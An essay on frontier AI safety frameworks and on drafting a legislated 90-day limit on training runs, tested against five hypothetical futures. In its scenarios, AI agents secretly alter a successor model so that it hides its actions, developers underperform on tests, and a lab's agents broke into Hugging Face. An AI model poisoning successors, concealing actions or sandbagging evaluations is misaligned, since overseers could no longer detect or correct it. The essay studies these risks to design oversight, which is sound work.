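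OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has something closer to an escape clause. If OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own. It must announce the change, judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Having to announce the change discourages OpenAI from using the clause freely, as the theory of escape clauses recommends. But the minimum level of safeguards depends on the least careful rival. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4, provided it judged the added risk to be small.

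### Acting because nobody can rule it out

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is evidence that a company can act on its own threshold even when this holds back its own work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, it declared that Astra had reached that level. When it began releasing the model two days later, it reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

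The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, so poor tests count against it instead of in its favor. Anthropic had used the same approach when it activated its biology safeguards in 2025.

The disadvantage is a larger number of false alarms. In an invented example, testers examine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Tests show it is safe | Tests are unclear | Tests show it is dangerous |
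|---|---|---|---|
| **10 dangerous models** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **90 harmless models** | 60 | 30 | 0 |

A trigger that requires proof of danger catches five of the ten dangerous models and raises no false alarms. A "cannot rule out" trigger catches all ten but also restricts 30 harmless models. That is six harmless models for each additional dangerous one, so the wider trigger is worthwhile if restricting a dangerous model prevents more than six times the loss that restricting a harmless one causes.

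That ratio gets worse as models become too capable for the tests to show they are safe. If the tests showed only 15 of the harmless models to be clearly safe, 75 would be unclear, and the benefit would have to be more than 15 times the loss. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover every model, since no test can reduce a probability to zero. A drafter should therefore specify how low the probability of danger must be to count as ruled out, for instance below 5 percent.

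False alarms also do less harm when somebody resolves them quickly. By its own account, OpenAI confirmed its suspicion after 25 days. If it had waited for proof, people would have spent those 25 days working with a Critical model under weaker controls. Anthropic had still not resolved its question about biology after nine months. The wording therefore suits computer attacks better than biological weapons, but for both it should set a date by which the developer must report what further tests have found.

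The Astra case is consistent with Karnofsky's argument that companies respond well to demands they can meet. OpenAI could meet the requirements within weeks, so it could declare the threshold crossed without giving up the product. It also had reason to be careful because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and some customers may have taken the announcement as an advertisement. Astra is still a clear case of a developer declaring that it had reached its own highest danger level and restricting a valuable model before it had proof.

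### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's research threshold was triggered in November 2026. Its August Risk Report had estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which reviewed an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

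The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's broader study estimated the current pace at roughly twice the earlier one, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range was too wide to determine from the data alone which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

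The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. Including expected doublings is useful when the evidence arrives late, since the research behind a new model is finished by the time anyone can test it. But outsiders can't check the expectation. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, saying they could help others move faster, and didn't disclose which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

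Anthropic declared its most serious research threshold met nine months after removing the implied pause. This lends some support to Karnofsky's view that a company will be more candid when candor has milder consequences. But the policy change may not be the only reason for the declaration, since a company can also face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors.

The consequences are modest compared with a pause. They include ambitious security research and detailed records of AI development, which AI systems check for suspicious behavior. Anthropic had also planned to make its own search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its public bounty program. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of that goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, as completed on 6 October, before the threshold was met.

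It isn't clear whether the stricter duties now apply. Outside review is required when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. The duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead depends on the same term. But the pace of progress can now meet the threshold without any particular model crossing it. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. When the company rewrote the trigger, it kept definitions that assume a single model. A drafter who changes a trigger should check every other clause that refers to it.

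Neither company appears to have replaced its framework since October, and version 3.4 was still Anthropic's policy in mid-November.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. He recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days before doing the same. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

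Anthropic did not say that its policy required the delay. That supports the argument that a company can be careful without binding itself, but it also means nobody outside the company could have predicted the delay or insisted on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't specify what evidence would convince it.

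## A draft clause tested against five futures

Suppose a legislature wants a binding version of the delay that Anthropic chose for itself in November 2026. It authorizes a 90-day limit on the largest AI training runs, to begin if AI systems take over AI research faster than safeguards can keep up. The clause below, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the drafting steps and is not a recommendation.

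A legislature that waited could have little time to act. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that full automation of AI research could speed up progress tenfold within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

### The first draft

> If a developer's scores on the national AI index rise at least twice as fast over three months as they did in 2025, that developer may not carry out any training run of more than 10^26 operations for the next 90 days.

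The index would combine the results of many tests, and a government agency would update it every week. The draft fixes the periods to compare because the choice of periods can decide the result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter post, describes Anthropic's own figures for how fast its models were improving. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the new trend starts with one model, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts with the next. With a threshold of two, only the second calculation would trigger the limit.

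The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth.

The table describes five futures in which to test the clause. The legislature would want the limit in all of them except the last.

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Expected event** | AI systems take over a developer's research. Its models improve three times as fast as in 2025, and its staff can't check the work properly. |
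| **Unlisted danger** | AI agents secretly alter the developer's next model so that it will hide its actions. Progress is no faster than usual, and the staff understand the work they ordered. |
| **Just below the line** | The expected event happens, but the developer gives the testers a weaker model than its best. The measured pace is 1.9 times that of 2025. |
| **Exhausted tests** | The expected event happens, but the models already pass nearly every test in the index, so their scores barely rise. |
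| **Harmless jump** | A developer uses far more compute than usual on one model. Its scores jump once, and its staff understand the work. |

Each future has some basis in recent events or warnings. For example, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

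In the expected future, the limit starts in week 7. After six and a half weeks, half of the three-month period has been at triple the normal pace and half at the normal pace, so the average is double the normal pace. The limit also starts in another future, where it isn't needed, because a harmless jump worth three months of normal progress doubles the average at once. In the other three futures, it never starts.

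### Defining the event

Draft 1 contains a number but doesn't mention the event that worries the legislature. Draft 2 therefore adds the condition that the faster progress must come from AI systems doing research that the developer's staff cannot adequately check.

This prevents a limit after the harmless jump, but the agency now has to investigate the cause. If that takes ten weeks, the limit in the expected future starts in week 17 instead of week 7.

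The word "adequately" could delay it further. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report.

### Choosing indicators

Draft 3 replaces the investigation with a measurement. One candidate is how much AI raises the productivity of a developer's staff, but nobody agrees on how much would be too much. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity boost about ten times larger than the one it had observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a roughly fortyfold speed-up in labor, but guesses that fivefold would be enough. A legislature could not sensibly pick a threshold from that range.

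*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) offers another candidate. Independent auditors choose a piece of a developer's research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, that work stops until they can. According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

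Under draft 3, the limit starts if the developer's measured pace has doubled and its staff have failed at least a quarter of their audits over twelve weeks. In the expected future, that happens in week 12.

The audits measure the half of the event that the index leaves out, but they are still a proxy, since people can fully understand a dangerous experiment. One of the 25 AI researchers surveyed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk behind it.

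Draft 3 also provides for tests that stop working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models can reproduce published research. Scores on it rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. If the testers certify that the index can no longer measure a developer's models, the condition on pace counts as met until they replace the tests. Meanwhile, the limit depends only on the audits, so developers have a reason to help build harder tests. With this provision, the limit starts in week 12 in the exhausted-tests future too.

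### Choosing who decides, and when

Under the first three drafts, a developer can contest the limit only in an ordinary court. The court in the Akorn merger case took twelve weeks from trial to ruling, nearly as long as the limit would last.

Two recent U.S. proposals differ on whether the decision or the appeal comes first. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that hasn't passed, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to shut down a system after a serious incident. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

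Anthropic has proposed the reverse. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, and only at the request of the Commerce Department. This better protects developers from a hasty official, but the danger continues while the judges deliberate.

Draft 4 follows the House bill's order but gives the appeal to an independent panel instead of the agency that imposed the limit. Meeting both numbers creates a presumption, so the limit starts at once, and the developer must then convince the panel that its staff can check the research. The panel has five days to rule, and the limit stays in place if the panel misses that deadline. This default matters because, as the Institute for Security and Technology says of a proposed US framework, a test before release means little if developers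 may go ahead whenever the testers run out of time.

The agency can also ask the panel to impose the limit when the numbers are not met but other evidence shows that the event has happened. In the just-below future, suppose the agency needs eight weeks after the failed audits to prove that the developer is hiding its real pace, and the panel needs another week to decide. The limit would start in week 21, and most of the harm may have occurred by then.

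### Making the line harder to avoid

Draft 5 requires developers to give the testers their strongest models, including unreleased ones. A company could still deliberately train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests detecting this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI auditors review the company's research. If the extra testing takes two weeks, the limit in the just-below future starts in week 14.

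The draft also adds a lower threshold below the main one. A developer whose pace reaches 1.5 times the 2025 pace must give 30 days' notice of any large training run, so it can no longer avoid every duty by staying at 1.9 times. The draft also adds together all training that builds on the same model, since a developer could otherwise split one large run into several small ones.

This doesn't solve every problem with the action itself. AI Futures Project points out that during a training pause, companies could still generate data for later runs and make existing models cheaper to use. A 90-day limit would therefore delay progress by less than 90 days.

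### Providing for surprises

None of the first five drafts helps if AI agents secretly alter the next model while progress is normal and the staff pass their audits. Draft 6 adds a reserve power to stop one training run for 14 days if the agency has credible evidence of a danger at least as serious as the one the clause describes. Only the legislature can extend the stop. For example, if the developer's security staff discover the alterations in week 9, the agency could stop the run in week 10.

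The power also covers dangers that arise during testing, which the AI Kill Switch Act may not. The bill applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and to systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI disclosed two days before its sponsors introduced the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), that breach began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

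The reserve power also makes a new mistake possible. After the harmless jump, an agency alarmed by the new model's abilities might stop the developer's next run for 14 days.

### How the six drafts perform

Each cell shows when the limit or pause starts, counted from the week the danger or the harmless jump begins, and who would have grounds to contest the result. The times assume that no court or panel suspends the limit.

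| Draft | Expected event | Unlisted danger | Just below the line | Exhausted tests | Harmless jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. One number** | Week 7; developer, in court | Never; nobody | Never; nobody | Never; nobody | Week 1; developer, in court |
| **2. Event defined** | Week 17; developer, in court | Never; nobody | Never; nobody | Never; nobody | Never; nobody |
| **3. Better indicators** | Week 12; developer, in court | Never; nobody | Never; nobody | Week 12; developer, in court | Never; nobody |
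| **4. Fast review** | Week 12; developer, before the panel | Never; nobody | Week 21; developer, before the panel | Week 12; developer, before the panel | Never; nobody |
| **5. Harder to avoid** | Week 12; developer, before the panel | Never; nobody | Week 14; developer, before the panel | Week 12; developer, before the panel | Never; nobody |
| **6. Reserve power** | Week 12; developer, before the panel | Week 10, for 14 days unless extended; developer, before the panel | Week 14; developer, before the panel | Week 12; developer, before the panel | Week 1, for 14 days; developer, before the panel |

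The final text reads as follows.

> 1. This section applies when AI systems do a developer's AI research faster than its staff can adequately check it.
> 2. The agency shall presume this if the developer's index scores have risen at least twice as fast over three months as in 2025, and its staff have failed at least a quarter of their audits over twelve weeks. If the testers certify that the index can no longer measure the developer's models, the condition on pace counts as met until they replace the tests.
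> 3. For the next 90 days, the developer may not use more than 10^26 operations to train any model. All training that builds on the same model counts together. The agency may repeat the limit only on new test and audit results.
> 4. The limit starts at once. The developer may appeal to the panel within 48 hours, and the panel shall rule within five days. The limit stands until the panel lifts it. The panel may also impose the limit if the agency proves that paragraph 1 applies.
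> 5. Developers shall give the testers their strongest models, including unreleased ones. A developer whose pace reaches 1.5 times that of 2025 shall give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10^26 operations.
> 6. The agency may stop one training run for 14 days on credible evidence of an equally serious danger that paragraph 1 does not cover, including one that arises during testing. The developer may appeal as in paragraph 4. Only the legislature may extend the pause, and the agency may use this power against a developer only twice a year.
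> 7. This section expires after two years.

### Comparing the first and last drafts

The final draft covers more futures than the first draft, but in the expected future it starts the limit five weeks later. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the other futures are.

Assume that exactly one of the five futures happens before the clause expires. A danger causes a loss of 4 each week until the limit starts, up to a total of 100 in week 25. A 90-day limit costs the developer and its customers 10, and a 14-day pause costs them 2. The audits and extra tests in the final draft cost 3 whatever happens. If the unlisted danger occurs, the legislature extends the pause to 90 days.

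In the expected future, the first draft therefore leads to a loss of 38 (7 × 4 + 10), and the final draft to a loss of 61 (12 × 4 + 10 + 3).

| Future | Probability | Loss under the first draft | Loss under the final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected event** | 50% | 38 | 61 |
| **Unlisted danger** | 10% | 100 | 53 |
| **Just below the line** | 10% | 100 | 69 |
| **Exhausted tests** | 10% | 100 | 61 |
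| **Harmless jump** | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| **Expected loss** | | **51.0** | **49.8** |

The final draft is only slightly better. If the probability of the unlisted danger falls to about 7.6 percent and the other four probabilities rise in proportion, the two drafts have equal expected losses. Below that, the first draft is better. If the unlisted danger were impossible, the expected losses would be 45.6 for the first draft and 49.4 for the final one. At 20 percent, they would be 56.4 and 50.2.

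The probability of the unlisted danger is a guess, so the calculation can't settle the choice, but it shows where more work would help. If the auditors needed ten weeks instead of twelve, and every date that depends on them moved up by two weeks, the final draft would be better even if the unlisted danger were impossible, by 43.2 to 45.6.

The reserve power is easier to justify than the final draft as a whole. It reduces the loss from the unlisted danger by 50 and adds 2 to the loss from the harmless jump. If the harmless jump is 20 percent likely, the power is worthwhile once the unlisted danger is more than 0.8 percent likely. But this calculation leaves out the risk that a government misuses the power.

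### What the final draft gives up

The first draft is one sentence long, and anyone with the index scores can check whether the limit applies. The final draft has seven paragraphs and needs testers, auditors and a panel, and possibly none of these will exist when the legislature votes. If the auditors are short of staff, the limit starts late or not at all.

Developers also lose certainty. Under the first draft, a company could calculate each week how close it was to the limit before committing money to a training run. Now it also has to guess how auditors will grade its staff, and the agency may stop a run because of a danger nobody has described.

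This matters more if the company doesn't trust the government. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favored one. AI Futures Project thinks rules based on judgments of risk are easier to abuse this way than compute limits that apply equally to all leading companies. The final draft limits one developer at a time, partly on the basis of audit grades, so a government could abuse it in the same way. The panel and the cap on repeated use reduce this risk but don't remove it.

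The Institute for Progress, a US policy organization, suggests that concrete thresholds might help opposing camps compromise. But sceptics who accepted the first draft because they expected the limit never to start may reject the final one, because the reserve power would let an agency stop a training run even if the limit never started. A legislature could vote on the reserve power separately, so that rejecting it would not defeat the rest of the clause.

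### Questions for reviewing a clause

Someone judging a clause that others have written can ask the following questions.

1. **Which serious event would the clause miss?** The exclusions are a good place to start, including any for events during testing.
2. **Who produces the figures, and do they gain from the result?** Under Anthropic's proposed bill, AI companies might pay the salaries of the evaluators who assess their models, according to Truthout.
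3. **What is the cheapest way to stay just below the line?** If it doesn't make anyone safer, the clause needs another indicator or a lower step.
4. **What happens if the tests stop working or the evaluators miss a deadline?** The text should say whether the action starts, continues or lapses.
5. **How much harm will have occurred before the action starts?** The answer should include the time needed for measurement, investigation and appeal.
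6. **Who can contest the decision, and does the action continue in the meantime?** Somebody should also be able to contest a failure to act.
7. **What ends the action?** The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. Another House bill, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes, would pause the development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. A government could prolong that pause by leaving posts empty.
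8. **Would the clause still be acceptable if the danger never came?** The Institute for Progress recommends measures that cost little or bring other benefits in that case, and that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage.
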